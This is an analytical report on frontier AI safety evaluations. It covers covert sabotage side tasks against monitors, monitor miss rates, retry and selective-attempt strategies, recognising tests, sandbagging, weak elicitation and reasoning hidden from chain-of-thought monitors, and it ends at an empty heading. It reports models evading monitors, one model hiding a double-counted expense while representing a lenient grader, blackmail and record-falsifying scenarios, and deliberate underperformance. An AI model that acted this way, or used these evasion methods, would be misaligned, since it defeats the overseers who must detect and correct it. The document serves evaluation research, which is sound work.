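SHADE-Arena's tasks are fairly artificial, so Anthropic also uses tests that look more like its own deployments. LinuxArena, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed with EquiStamp, puts the agent on a real Linux machine and gives it a software engineering or system administration job, along with a side task such as weakening a firewall rule. Anthropic's earlier cards used a subset of LinuxBench, a similar test that Redwood Research was still developing.

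Anthropic ran Mythos Preview without extended thinking on a sample of 200 of LinuxBench's 1,948 pairs of main and side tasks. The model completed the side task in 69 of them, or about 35%. Its stealth success rate, which Anthropic showed only in a chart, was not clearly different from Opus 4.6's because the margins of error were wide. Mythos 5, which Anthropic later tested with extended thinking, had a stealth success rate of zero when the monitor reasoned before scoring each run.

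Anthropic found that Opus 5 completed the side task on LinuxArena more often than recent Opus models, but the monitor caught nearly all of those attempts. Its stealth success rate was below 1%, about the same as earlier Claude models. If it completed the side task in at least a third of its runs, the monitor missed fewer than 3% of the completed attempts. Mythos Preview was again the exception. Anthropic reported that it scored much higher than the other models but showed its rate only in a chart.

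Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, had a stealth success rate of about 13% with extended thinking and 22% without, the highest of any model it had released. Without extended thinking, the model completed the side task in about half of its attempts, which suggests that the monitor missed around 44% of the completed side tasks (22% divided by 50%). This was despite the monitor being a newer model than the one that had caught nearly everything Opus 5 did.

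Some of the rise from below 1% in July to 13% in September came from a change in the testing method. Anthropic had begun searching for the most effective instructions, and these markedly raised the rates of every model it compared except Sonnet 5, which stayed near zero. But Mythos 5.1 gained the most, and it still had the highest rate when every model had the same choice of instructions and faced the same monitor. That part of the increase is hard to attribute to the method, and it is the best evidence in these cards that covert ability is still growing, since SHADE-Arena showed no gain over Mythos Preview.

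Mythos 5.1 also needed little written reasoning to complete the side tasks, and its SHADE-Arena results were almost the same with extended thinking on or off. This leaves less evidence for a monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning. Anthropic treated the results as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor, but noted that a large majority of attempts still failed to complete the side task undetected.

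### Tests by other organisations

The UK AI Security Institute used its own test, ControlArena, to evaluate a pre-release version of Mythos 5, and ranked the models differently from Anthropic. It judged Mythos 5 more capable of completing harmful side tasks undetected than either Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8, according to findings Anthropic published in the model's system card. Against a weak monitor that judged the agent by its actions, Mythos 5 completed the side task in over 60% of runs, and the monitor's AUROC was below 60%.

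AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen covert run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest run. Guessing would score 50%, so this monitor did little better than guessing. A stronger monitor did substantially better but still missed some side tasks.

The two rankings are probably compatible. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 gave itself away in its reasoning, which a monitor that looks only at actions would not see. The institute's result therefore fits better with the hidden-scratchpad condition, where Mythos 5 nearly matched Mythos Preview. That result is also a reason not to take the near-zero score as evidence that the newer model had become worse at covert work.

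In 2025, Google DeepMind tested stealth with five challenges that a model either passes or fails. The best models of May 2025 passed two. This score is easy to understand but coarse. A model that nearly passes the other three gets the same score as one that makes no progress on them, so the score could stay at two for several generations of models while the underlying ability grew.

### Repeated and selective attempts

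Retries help an agent less under monitoring than they do in replication tests, because a flagged attempt can lead a person to stop it.

Let *s* be the chance that an attempt is a stealth success and *f* the chance that the monitor flags it. The remaining attempts fail without attracting attention, so the agent can try again. If every attempt has the same odds and the first flag ends the matter, the chance that the agent succeeds before the monitor catches it is:

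s / (s + f)

With *s* at 4% and *f* at 80%, this is just under 5%, so retries hardly help. With *s* at 20% and *f* at 50%, it is about 29%. These figures are illustrative, and the results hold only if somebody acts on the flag before the agent tries again. If reviewers take days to look at flagged runs, or dismiss them as false alarms, the agent's odds rise towards what they would be without monitoring.

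The formula also assumes that an agent can't tell which attempts the monitor will miss. If it could, it would make only those attempts, and an average over 24 tasks would understate its chances. Anthropic tested this by instructing the version of Mythos Preview that did best on these tests to act only when it was confident of escaping notice. On SHADE-Arena, which the researchers had used to refine the instructions, the model made fewer attempts and a larger share succeeded. Under the most selective instructions, it attempted only one task, and the monitor consistently failed to catch it there. On LinuxBench, which they had not used to refine the instructions, the model also made fewer attempts, but it chose the wrong tasks and a smaller share succeeded.

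A model might also avoid detection by acting so rarely that testers never see it. Anthropic tests this ability by telling a model to take a harmless action 1% of the time, which should produce about 40 cases in 4,000 runs. Models from Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5.1 took the action at least once when the instructions gave them a source of randomness or a procedure for making one. Anthropic reported that none of the models it tested ever took the action when they had to find a source of randomness themselves.

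## Situational awareness and recognising a test

In covert-action tests, evaluators tell the agent in its instructions that a monitor will review its work. Outside a test, the agent would have to discover this for itself, and it would benefit from knowing whether it was in a test or in real use. Evaluators measure this kind of knowledge by testing whether a model can work out and use facts about its own set-up, asking it to tell tests from real use, and counting how often it mentions unprompted that it may be in a test.

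The first two measure capability and the third measures propensity, so the results can move in different directions. A model might find the file that holds its own settings but not notice that the person emailing it is fictional. A model that identifies tests well when asked might never mention them unprompted, because the question doesn't come up in its reasoning or because training has made it less likely to write such thoughts down.

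### Google DeepMind's eleven challenges

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, tests whether an agent can discover and use facts about its own deployment. It sets eleven challenges on a simulated Linux computer, where the agent can edit its own code and settings. The agent is given a goal, but some constraint prevents it from reaching that goal. In one challenge, it needs information from a database, but its settings disable the tool for reading the database. The agent isn't told about the constraint, so noticing it is the main part of the test.

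Each model makes 50 attempts at each challenge and passes if it succeeds in at least 20% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models tested by May 2025, passed two each. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google DeepMind added later, passed three. On four of the challenges, no model succeeded in any attempt. Phuong and colleagues would stop treating low situational awareness as evidence of safety once a model passed nine challenges.

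As with Google DeepMind's stealth challenges, the number of passes can understate progress, in this case between the two Gemini models. Deep Think's extra pass came on a challenge that requires an agent to read its own logs, where the success rate rose from 18% to 34%. The largest gain, from 22% to 78%, was on a challenge about file permissions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed that one, so the gain did not add to the count.

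Models usually failed because they didn't notice the constraint or didn't try changing their settings. They succeeded far more often when Phuong and colleagues told them about the relevant settings. Because the same weakness caused failures on several challenges, a model that habitually inspected its own set-up could pass many more at once, and scores might jump instead of climbing gradually. The researchers expected improvement soon.

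Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment risk as exploratory. Version 3.1 of its safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, now includes a capability level for stealth and situational awareness that the company tracks.

### Telling a test from real use

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute used two methods to study whether models can recognise its tests. In the pairwise method, a model reads one transcript from a test and one from real use, then picks the test. Guessing would score 50%. In the other method, the researchers load a single transcript into the model's context as if the model had just taken part, then ask the model whether the interaction was a test.

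A model could recognise a test from the task or from the environment, for instance because a simulated user behaves oddly. To separate the two, the researchers had a language model summarise ordinary tasks from records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then ran those tasks in their simulated environment. Models could barely tell the simulated transcripts from the real ones. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate, at 62%, and most of the others did worse than chance.

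The same models were much better at recognising simulated transcripts when the scenarios gave them a chance to sabotage AI safety research. Their explanations often cited the situation's high stakes and sensitivity. The study also covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but did not test GPT-5 on recognition.

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid if the model recognises it from the task. The model would also be suspicious if the same sensitive task came up in real use, so its behaviour in the test would still be informative. This argument doesn't apply to clues in the environment, which would let a model behave differently in a test than in an otherwise identical real job.

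Later results suggest that models are getting better at spotting those clues. The institute tested how well five Claude models could tell real transcripts from synthetic reproductions, and Anthropic published the results in its system card for Opus 5. Pairwise accuracy was 72% for Opus 4.7, 84% for Mythos Preview, 86% for Opus 4.8, 88% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. These scores can be compared with each other because all five models answered the same prompts. They can't be compared with the earlier 62%, because the institute had switched to prompts that raised every model's score.

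A model that could distinguish tests from real use with 95% accuracy would still not reliably hide frequent misbehaviour. If it misbehaved whenever it believed a situation was real, and mistook 5% of tests for real use, it would misbehave about 50 times in 1,000 tests that gave it an opportunity. A model that misbehaved only when it was nearly certain the situation was real would be much harder to catch, though it would also pass up many real opportunities. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss such a model.

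### How often models mention being tested

To measure how often a model says it might be in a test, evaluators have a language model search the transcripts for such mentions, including in the chain of thought if they can read it. The UK institute found no mentions by GPT-5, but it couldn't see that model's reasoning. A model may also mention a test without believing it is in one. In the institute's case study, models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

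To keep the comparisons fair, the table pairs results from the same test, or from different points in the same training run.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's scenarios, with reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 36.3% | Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release: 17.1% |
| Apollo Research's test environments | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
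| Experimental OpenAI training run, reported in September 2025 | 2% | 20.6% |

The model's spoken awareness of being tested rose tenfold during the training run, so two releases can differ in this awareness without differing in size or general ability.

The results for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used six environments designed to reveal strategic deception and sabotage. The rate at which Astra suspected a test rose further, to 50.6%, at its maximum reasoning setting. For the replayed tasks, OpenAI took real coding sessions by its staff, had each model redo the final turn, and simulated the software tools' responses. Models also occasionally suspected a test in the original sessions, at a rate of 0.76%, but this is only a rough baseline for Astra because several models produced those sessions.

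These OpenAI results all show an increase, but the Claude results are mixed. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Opus 4.8 also mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. However, results from Petri, an open-source testing tool, showed the opposite. Opus 5 then mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 in about 3,200 simulated sessions, and Anthropic could not explain why.

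In the UK institute's own tests, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs. The rate was 2.8% when it had to continue a run in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging research. The institute attributed these low rates mainly to its more realistic environments. If the institute is right, a fall in such rates over time can reflect better tests as well as changes in the models.

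### Why a fall in mentions need not mean a fall in awareness

Leaving aside mentions that reflect no real belief, the spoken rate has two parts:

spoken rate = P(recognises the test) × P(mentions it, given recognition)

The published rate at which models mention being tested can fall even as they recognise more tests. For example, a model that recognises 40% of tests and mentions half of those has a rate of 20%. If its successor recognises 80% but mentions only a tenth of those, the rate falls to 8%. Opus 5 fits this pattern, since it mentioned tests less than the other models in Anthropic's audit but was the best at identifying them when the UK institute asked.

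Anthropic looked for signs that Opus 5 recognised tests without saying so, using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. An investigating model compared these descriptions with what Opus 5 had written. One of the main patterns it found was that Opus 5 internally represented a task as having a grader or hidden test to satisfy.

In one example, Opus 5 was auditing expenses with a prompt that did not mention grading. It noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. In its written reasoning, it proposed including both charges and noting the overlap. At the same point, the tool's descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted total without noting the overlap, and none of the visible text mentioned a grader.

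This is good evidence that Opus 5 can represent a grader without writing about one, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, and it took the readings from an earlier version of the model. The descriptions are also another system's translation and could be wrong. Representing a grader is also not the same as suspecting a safety test, because a model trained on graded tasks might expect grading everywhere. However, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment settings, which suggests that the expectation depends at least partly on the situation.

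*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence for six other models. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could separate test prompts from deployment prompts. Yet for every model, more than 93.9% of 3,000 written samples showed no awareness of a test. This difference doesn't prove that the models silently recognised most tests. Test prompts may differ from ordinary requests in wording and subject, and a probe can detect such differences even if they never affect what the model does.

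The outside critique *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* concludes that Anthropic's card underestimated the model's evaluation awareness. The evidence on silent awareness makes that plausible, but nobody has yet measured such awareness well enough to correct the published rates.

### Whether awareness makes models look safer

The usual argument is that a model which recognises a test has a reason to behave well during it. It has less reason to do so in deployment, so tests would understate how often it misbehaves there.

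Let *r* be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, *a* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *b* its rate in the others:

measured rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

If a model recognises a fraction *r* of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour combines its rate in those tests, *a*, with its rate in the tests it fails to recognise, *b*. If it behaves in deployment as it does in the tests it fails to recognise, its true rate is *b*, and the measured rate differs from it by *r* × (*a* − *b*). The measured rate is therefore too low when *a* is lower than *b*. In the most extreme case, the model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, and the true rate is the measured rate divided by 1 − *r*. The true rate is therefore at most twice the measured rate if the model recognises half of the tests, and at most 20 times the measured rate if it recognises 95% of them.

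Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Astra were as prone to this as Sol and held back only when it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs. It said it was being tested far less often than that, so spoken awareness alone cannot account for the improvement, though Astra may also have recognised tests without saying so. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, citing the model's awareness of tests and the short testing period.

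On the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. This also suggests that Astra's improvement didn't come only from behaving well in tests it had openly recognised.

An Anthropic experiment on Opus 4.6, quoted and discussed in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives more direct evidence that awareness of being tested can improve behaviour. Anthropic used a technique called steering to suppress the model's internal representations associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the organisation deploying it, while other behaviour changed little. Steering reduced the awareness the model voiced more than the awareness it left unvoiced, so the experiment may understate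 the effect of awareness. Anthropic also suggested that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing the suspicion would also make the model worse at spotting real misuse, and the original test results would not have been misleading.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that awareness that a situation is artificial can also accompany worse behaviour. They studied Gemini in three sets of scenarios, including one where an AI system can blackmail an executive to avoid deletion and another where it can falsify records to meet a target. They used a language model to judge from Gemini's reasoning whether Gemini had recognised the situation as artificial and, if so, what kind of situation it thought it was in.

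Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when it clearly recognised that the situation was artificial as it did overall. It behaved better when it treated the scenario in its reasoning as a trap or a safety test, and worse when it treated it as a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. In several examples, Gemini compared the scenario to a capture-the-flag challenge, a security game in which players win by unconventional means.

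These opposing effects can cancel out. Suppose Gemini suspected a trap in 30% of runs and never misbehaved in those, took the scenario for a puzzle in 20% and misbehaved in 10% of those, and suspected nothing in the other 50% and misbehaved in 4% of those. Its overall rate of misbehaviour would be 4%, the same as if it had never suspected anything, even though awareness had changed how likely it was to misbehave in half of the runs.

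The Google DeepMind researchers do not claim that Gemini's interpretation caused its actions. They also chose the scenarios because Gemini's behaviour in them was striking, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably behaved as intended. The finding therefore refutes the claim that awareness always makes a model look safer, but it cannot be used to estimate how often awareness makes a model look less safe.

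A model that misbehaves when it thinks it is in a game may still be dangerous. If it readily treats ethical conflicts as puzzles, it could do the same in a real situation that resembled a puzzle. In its findings on Astra, the UK institute noted that in past security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going beyond their authorised scope.

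Whether awareness of a test raises or lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour therefore depends on how the model interprets the test's purpose. For Claude, the steering experiment is some evidence that awareness lowers the measured rate, though the effect was modest. For Gemini, the measured rate in a given test could be too high or too low. Without evidence about how a particular model interprets a particular test, the model's score doesn't establish a minimum or a maximum for its rate of misbehaviour in real use.

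## Sandbagging and weak elicitation: why a score is a lower bound

Errors in tests of what a model can do usually make the score too low. Completing a task shows that an agent can do it, but a failure may mean that the agent lacks the ability, that it is holding back on purpose (sandbagging), or that the testers' elicitation was too weak to bring the ability out. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on ability, unless chance or a loophole in the scoring has inflated it.

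### Telling a model to sandbag

Researchers test whether a model can sandbag by instructing it to. They might tell it to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, then compare its scores with and without the instruction. A model that sandbags well scores lower on those questions, keeps its usual score on harmless ones and gives a monitor no clear sign that it is underperforming on purpose.

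The UK AI Security Institute concludes in its trends report that models can sandbag when researchers tell them to. Some underperform subtly enough to fool automated monitors, which is easier on complex tasks. In its own tests, the institute elicited subtle sandbagging even from open-weight models several generations behind the frontier.

Anthropic (2025) ran a harder version for its pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4. The model had to do machine learning research deliberately badly while a weaker model looked for signs of sabotage. Anthropic used a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and adjusted the instructions by hand to make the sabotage less blatant. Opus 4 lowered its performance about as much as the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did and looked slightly less suspicious, but the difference was within the margin of error. Generally,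 either its sabotage was obvious often enough for the monitor to catch, or its work was still adequate. When it was instructed to imitate a weaker model, its sabotage had almost no effect.

This comparison gives no sign that the ability to sandbag on research grew between the two models. But it covers only one step in the series, and weak elicitation can lower the score on a sandbagging test too. Anthropic said it lacked high confidence in its elicitation on this test because the result depends on how the model balances doing damage against staying unnoticed, which is hard to tune.

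### Detecting deliberate failure

The UK institute has tried to detect sandbagging with black-box monitors, which read what the model writes, including its chain of thought, and with probes of the model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of task difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a more complex task with external tools, both became less accurate.

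The institute suggests that sandbagging is harder to detect on hard tasks because monitors, especially black-box ones, confuse it with honest mistakes, which are more common on those tasks. Suppose a model normally fails 5% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and sandbagging adds 20 percentage points to both rates. A monitor that flagged every failure as sandbagging would be right 80% of the time on the easy tasks (20 of every 25 failures) but only 25% of the time on the hard ones (20 of every 80). This is a problem because evaluators need hard tasks to measure the most capable models.

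The institute found sandbagging harder to detect when it had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when it had prompted the model to sandbag. A model that sandbagged of its own accord would have no such prompt, so tests on prompted models may overstate how easy it would be to detect.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar miss. In an earlier exercise, automated auditors examined ten models that researchers had prompted to behave oddly, and identified the problem in seven. One of the three they missed was passively sandbagging on research, behavior that can look like a lack of ability.

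### What transcript audits have found

Whether models sandbag without being told to is a question about propensity. The UK AI Security Institute used a black-box monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no case in which a model reasoned in its chain of thought about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, a model noticed the test and acted differently. Outside researchers also found no reasoning about deliberate underperformance when they looked for it in models released in 2025.

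A sample of that size would probably reveal even rare sandbagging if the model wrote about it. If a model stated an intention to sandbag in one of every 900 runs, and the monitor recognised every statement, a random sample of 2,700 runs would miss them all only about 5% of the time. But the audit gives no upper bound on how often a model sandbags without mentioning it.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a smaller audit of 850 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests: 500 on chemical and biological weapons, 200 on cyberattacks and 150 on AI research. A model graded each transcript for sandbagging or general strangeness, and 18 scored high enough to examine more closely. In 16 of these, Opus 5 had found a way to gain points from the grader but decided not to use it, usually because it considered this gaming the test. That choice lowers the score without hiding the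 ability the test is meant to measure. The other two came from biosecurity tasks. In one, the model left out limitations and possible fixes it had judged out of scope. In the other, its answer didn't match the method it had just described. Anthropic generally saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

Only the 200 cyber transcripts came from the final version of Opus 5. If that version had openly sandbagged in 1% of cyber runs, there would have been about a 13% chance that none of the 200 transcripts showed it. The 500 chemical and biological transcripts came from a helpful-only version. That version is good for measuring ability because it doesn't refuse, but it might lack a tendency to sandbag that the released model has. The audit also left out the tests of covert action, so it doesn't directly check Opus 5's low stealth scores.

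For Opus 4.6, Anthropic added a check that doesn't depend on what the model writes. If a model began to sandbag partway through training, its score on some tasks might fall from one saved version to the next. Anthropic compared versions on about 200 tasks and found clear drops on eight. It attributed three to refusals, two to tests that the model had nearly mastered and could cheat on, and one to a quirk that appeared only in shorter contexts. It had no clear explanation for the other two, both on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear subjects, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation.

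Anthropic's steering experiment on Opus 4.6 also included two sets of biology questions. For these, Anthropic suppressed the model's representations of refusing as well as those of being tested. If the model had been holding back because it recognised a test, its score should have risen, but it didn't change significantly. This is evidence against sandbagging on those questions, though the suppression was only partial. Anthropic wrote that, even with these checks, sandbagging "could easily go undetected" if it was subtle enough and the model never put it into words.

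OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. According to the AI publication Transformer, OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, it "would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as being "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it disliked. Williams was expressing a concern and OpenAI was describing the limits of its detection, so neither statement shows that Astra sandbagged. When OpenAI amended the card on 9 September 2026, it added that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

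Researchers could test Williams's suspicion by giving a model the same tasks under two descriptions, one presenting the work as a way to limit what AI models can do and the other giving it an unrelated purpose. A lower score under the first description would suggest the model was holding back. Anthropic piloted small assessments of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but did not develop one sensitive enough to identify subtle sandbagging.

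### When testers fail to bring out an ability

Weak elicitation doesn't require the model to have a motive, and there is much better evidence for it than for sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute compared scores on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, using a basic scaffold and the best scaffold built by outside developers. In late 2024, when the gap was widest, the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, the newest model in a basic scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. Anyone who tested each new model only in the basic scaffold would have underestimated what agents could already do.

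The gap can be large enough to change a safety judgement. Anthropic tested how much Opus 4.6 could speed up a piece of low-level code, and counted a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. With a new scaffold, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup, more than double its result in the standard set-up. The standard result must therefore have been below 214-fold, which misses the 300-fold threshold.

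Tests of covert behaviour are especially sensitive to elicitation because the agent must both do the task and judge how cautious to be. For example, better instructions made a large difference to Mythos 5's stealth success rate.

### The subversion-strategy test

Anthropic's results on Subversion Strategy Eval, a test published by Mallen and colleagues in 2024, show how weak elicitation can make a series of scores unreliable. The test measures whether a model can misbehave rarely enough that spot checks miss it, but often enough that it happens at least once.

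In the simplest version, the model plays a game of many rounds and answers "safe" or "backdoor" in each. It is told how many rounds there are and how many an auditor will check, but not which ones, and it has no memory of earlier rounds. It wins if it answers "backdoor" at least once but never in a round the auditor checks. In Anthropic's tests, the auditor checked 10% of rounds.

Since every round looks the same to the model, it can only answer "backdoor" with some probability *p* each time. In a game of 100 rounds with 10 checks, its chance of winning is:

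(1 − *p*)¹⁰ × [1 − (1 − *p*)⁹⁰]

The first factor is the chance that it gets through every check, and the second is the chance that it acts at least once elsewhere. The best possible *p* gives a win rate of about 70%, and this maximum is the same in longer games with the same share of checks. But the model must control *p* much more finely in longer games. A model that answered "backdoor" 1% of the time would win 54% of 100-round games and fewer than 1% of 5,000-round games.

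Opus 4 did badly at this version. Without extended thinking, it won 7.2% of the 100-round games and none with 500 rounds or more, significantly worse than Sonnet 3.7. With extended thinking, it won 35% of the 100-round games but still none with 1,000 rounds. Anthropic treated the results without extended thinking as more realistic, because a model that reasons in text about misbehaving reveals its intentions.

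In a second version, the model also sees a message each round that comes from either a test or a real user, and the auditor checks only the test messages. Without extended thinking, Opus 4 won 75.3% of the 5,000-round games, compared with 6.3% for Sonnet 3.7.

That jump is mostly evidence that Opus 4 can recognise tests. A win rate of 75.3% is above the ceiling for a model that acts at random, so Opus 4 was probably using the messages to tell when the auditor was checking. Anthropic drew the same conclusion and called the improvement concerning, though it noted that the test messages were easy to identify. Someone who saw only this version would conclude that the ability to evade spot checks had risen twelvefold in one generation, whereas the simpler version alone would suggest that it had fallen.

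Anthropic used the same basic prompt for both models and did not try to find the best instructions for either. It suggested that Opus 4 did worse on the simpler version because training does not directly reward acting rarely, and it acknowledged that this drop in performance cast some doubt on the results.

The results were in greater doubt by the next report, in February 2026. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "clearly under-elicited" on the test, enough to undermine its confidence in the results, and said it had no alternative test ready. It therefore had no usable estimate of this ability for its most capable model at the time. If the basic prompt suited Opus 4 just as poorly, the zeros from 2025 are weak evidence of what that model could have done.

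### How a growing shortfall flattens a trend

Let the hidden share be the fraction of a model's true score that a test fails to show, whether because the model holds back or because the elicitation is weak. Then:

observed score = true score × (1 − hidden share)

The table applies this to three successive models whose true scores rise by 15 points each time. The numbers are invented.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
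|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Observed score if the test always hides 20% | 32 | 44 | 56 |
| Observed score if the test hides 0%, then 20%, then 40% | 40 | 44 | 42 |

When the hidden share is constant, every observed score is too low, but the trend is still visible. The observed scores rise by 12 points per model instead of 15, and their percentage growth matches that of the true scores. The trend almost disappears when the hidden share grows. Between the second and third models, the true score rises by 27%, but the share that the test measures falls by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, so the observed score falls.

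By the same formula, the observed score could stay at 40 while the true score rose to 70 only if the hidden share reached 43%. Weak elicitation can produce gaps that large. If a better scaffold raises success by 40%, the basic one missed about 29% of what the agent could do. Opus 4.6's standard set-up on the code-speed task missed more than half. No comparable measurement exists for spontaneous sandbagging, so weak elicitation is the likelier cause of a large shortfall in today's scores.

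But the shortfall flattens a trend only if it grows from one model to the next, and the evidence on that is mixed. Newer models are better at recognising tests, which a model would have to do to sandbag selectively. Prompts written for older models may also work less well on newer ones. On the other hand, the gap between basic and advanced scaffolds on SWE-bench had narrowed in the UK institute's latest results, though the institute couldn't tell whether this would last.

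A shrinking shortfall creates the opposite error. If three models all had a true score of 50 and testing missed 40% of it, then 20%, then none, the observed scores would rise from 30 to 40 to 50 with no growth in ability. Testers can guard against this by retesting older models whenever they improve their methods, as Anthropic did when it compared Mythos 5.1 with earlier models. A flat series of scores could also have other explanations, including a real halt in progress.

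Anthropic argued from the trend across models that Opus 4's poor reliability on long tasks was real. Earlier models had also been unreliable and had improved gradually, so for Opus 4 to be faking, models would have had to go quickly from real unreliability to high reliability combined with the skill and inclination to hide it. This is a good argument against a large, sudden deception, but a weaker one against hidden ability that grows a little with each model. Anthropic's comparison of saved versions of Opus 4.6 could also miss sandbagging, because Anthropic looked for clear drops in performance, and a sandbagging model whose true ability was rising might show only a plateau.

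### Training as a remedy

Testers can reduce both problems by training a copy of the model on the task and testing it again. Training adjusts the model's weights to improve its score, so it pushes a model that is holding back toward its full ability. It can also bring out abilities that prompting missed. If the score jumps after a few examples of a difficult task, the model probably had most of the ability already. If the score climbs slowly over long training, the model may be learning something new, in which case the final score would overstate what the original could do.

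Anthropic relies on this reasoning for ordinary technical work. It had trained Opus 4 hard for reliable performance and thought that sandbagging despite that training would be very difficult. It added that the model would gain little by sandbagging, because Anthropic uses unreliable models less widely and gives them less access.

Training may not bring out a model's full ability. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's better attempts, so it can't reinforce an ability the model never shows during training. Testers can instead train the model on correct solutions, but they may not have any for the hardest tasks.

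A failure to improve a score through fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. Anthropic tried a small amount of fine-tuning to make Opus 4 better at SHADE-Arena, the covert side-task test, but it did not work. Light fine-tuning of slightly earlier models on similar tasks had not produced meaningful gains either. The models may already have been performing near their limits, or the training may have been too light to elicit more.

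Protection against sandbagging also depends on what the developer trains the model to do. Anthropic considered sandbagging unlikely on mathematics and software tasks because it had trained Opus 4.6 to do well at them. It found sandbagging harder to rule out on sabotage tests, though still unlikely. Anthropic did not aim to raise or lower the model's performance on those tests in training, and it did no targeted fine-tuning to maximize performance on SHADE-Arena. Replication tests rely heavily on software skills that developers work hard to improve, so a low score on them is probably closer to the model's real ability than a low success rate on stealth tests.

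## Control over visible reasoning

Several models scored low on stealth tests because they wrote about the covert task in their chain of thought, where the monitor could read it. Such monitoring protects people only while models need to write out their plans and can't easily control what they write. Both conditions weakened in OpenAI's models during 2026.

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, so to solve a long problem it has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought and build on them. If working out a covert plan takes that much reasoning, the plan will appear there too.

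OpenAI gave models a software job and told them to also solve an unrelated maths problem without a monitor noticing. It chose problems that took GPT-6 Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so that the model would have to reason in writing. Neither Astra nor its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the problems undetected. Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it could usually solve. Astra solved those, but the monitor caught it every time. However, the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a monitor watching for a real plan would have less information about what to look for.

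Evaluators measure how much a model can do without written reasoning, how well it can shape its chain of thought when told to (controllability), and how well a monitor can tell from the chain of thought what the model did (monitorability). Monitorability can fall because a model writes less, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

### Ability without written reasoning

Redwood Research had models answer questions that required combining two or three facts, without writing out any reasoning. With the better of two prompts, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% of the two-step questions and 7% of the three-step ones. Gemini 3 Pro, released later in 2025, answered 60% and 34%. With the other prompt, Opus 4 answered only 17% of the two-step questions, and Gemini 3 Pro was still ahead.

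The UK AI Security Institute measures a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps as a time horizon, the length of problem that the model solves half the time. In Astra's system card, OpenAI published horizons on competition mathematics of 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, more than an eightfold increase between successive flagship models. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. Skill at competition mathematics may also be a poor guide to a model's ability to plan sabotage.

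Astra's ability to work without a chain of thought matters even though OpenAI does not plan to let users switch the model's reasoning off. In OpenAI's monitoring tests, Astra produced empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often than Sol did.

### Controllability

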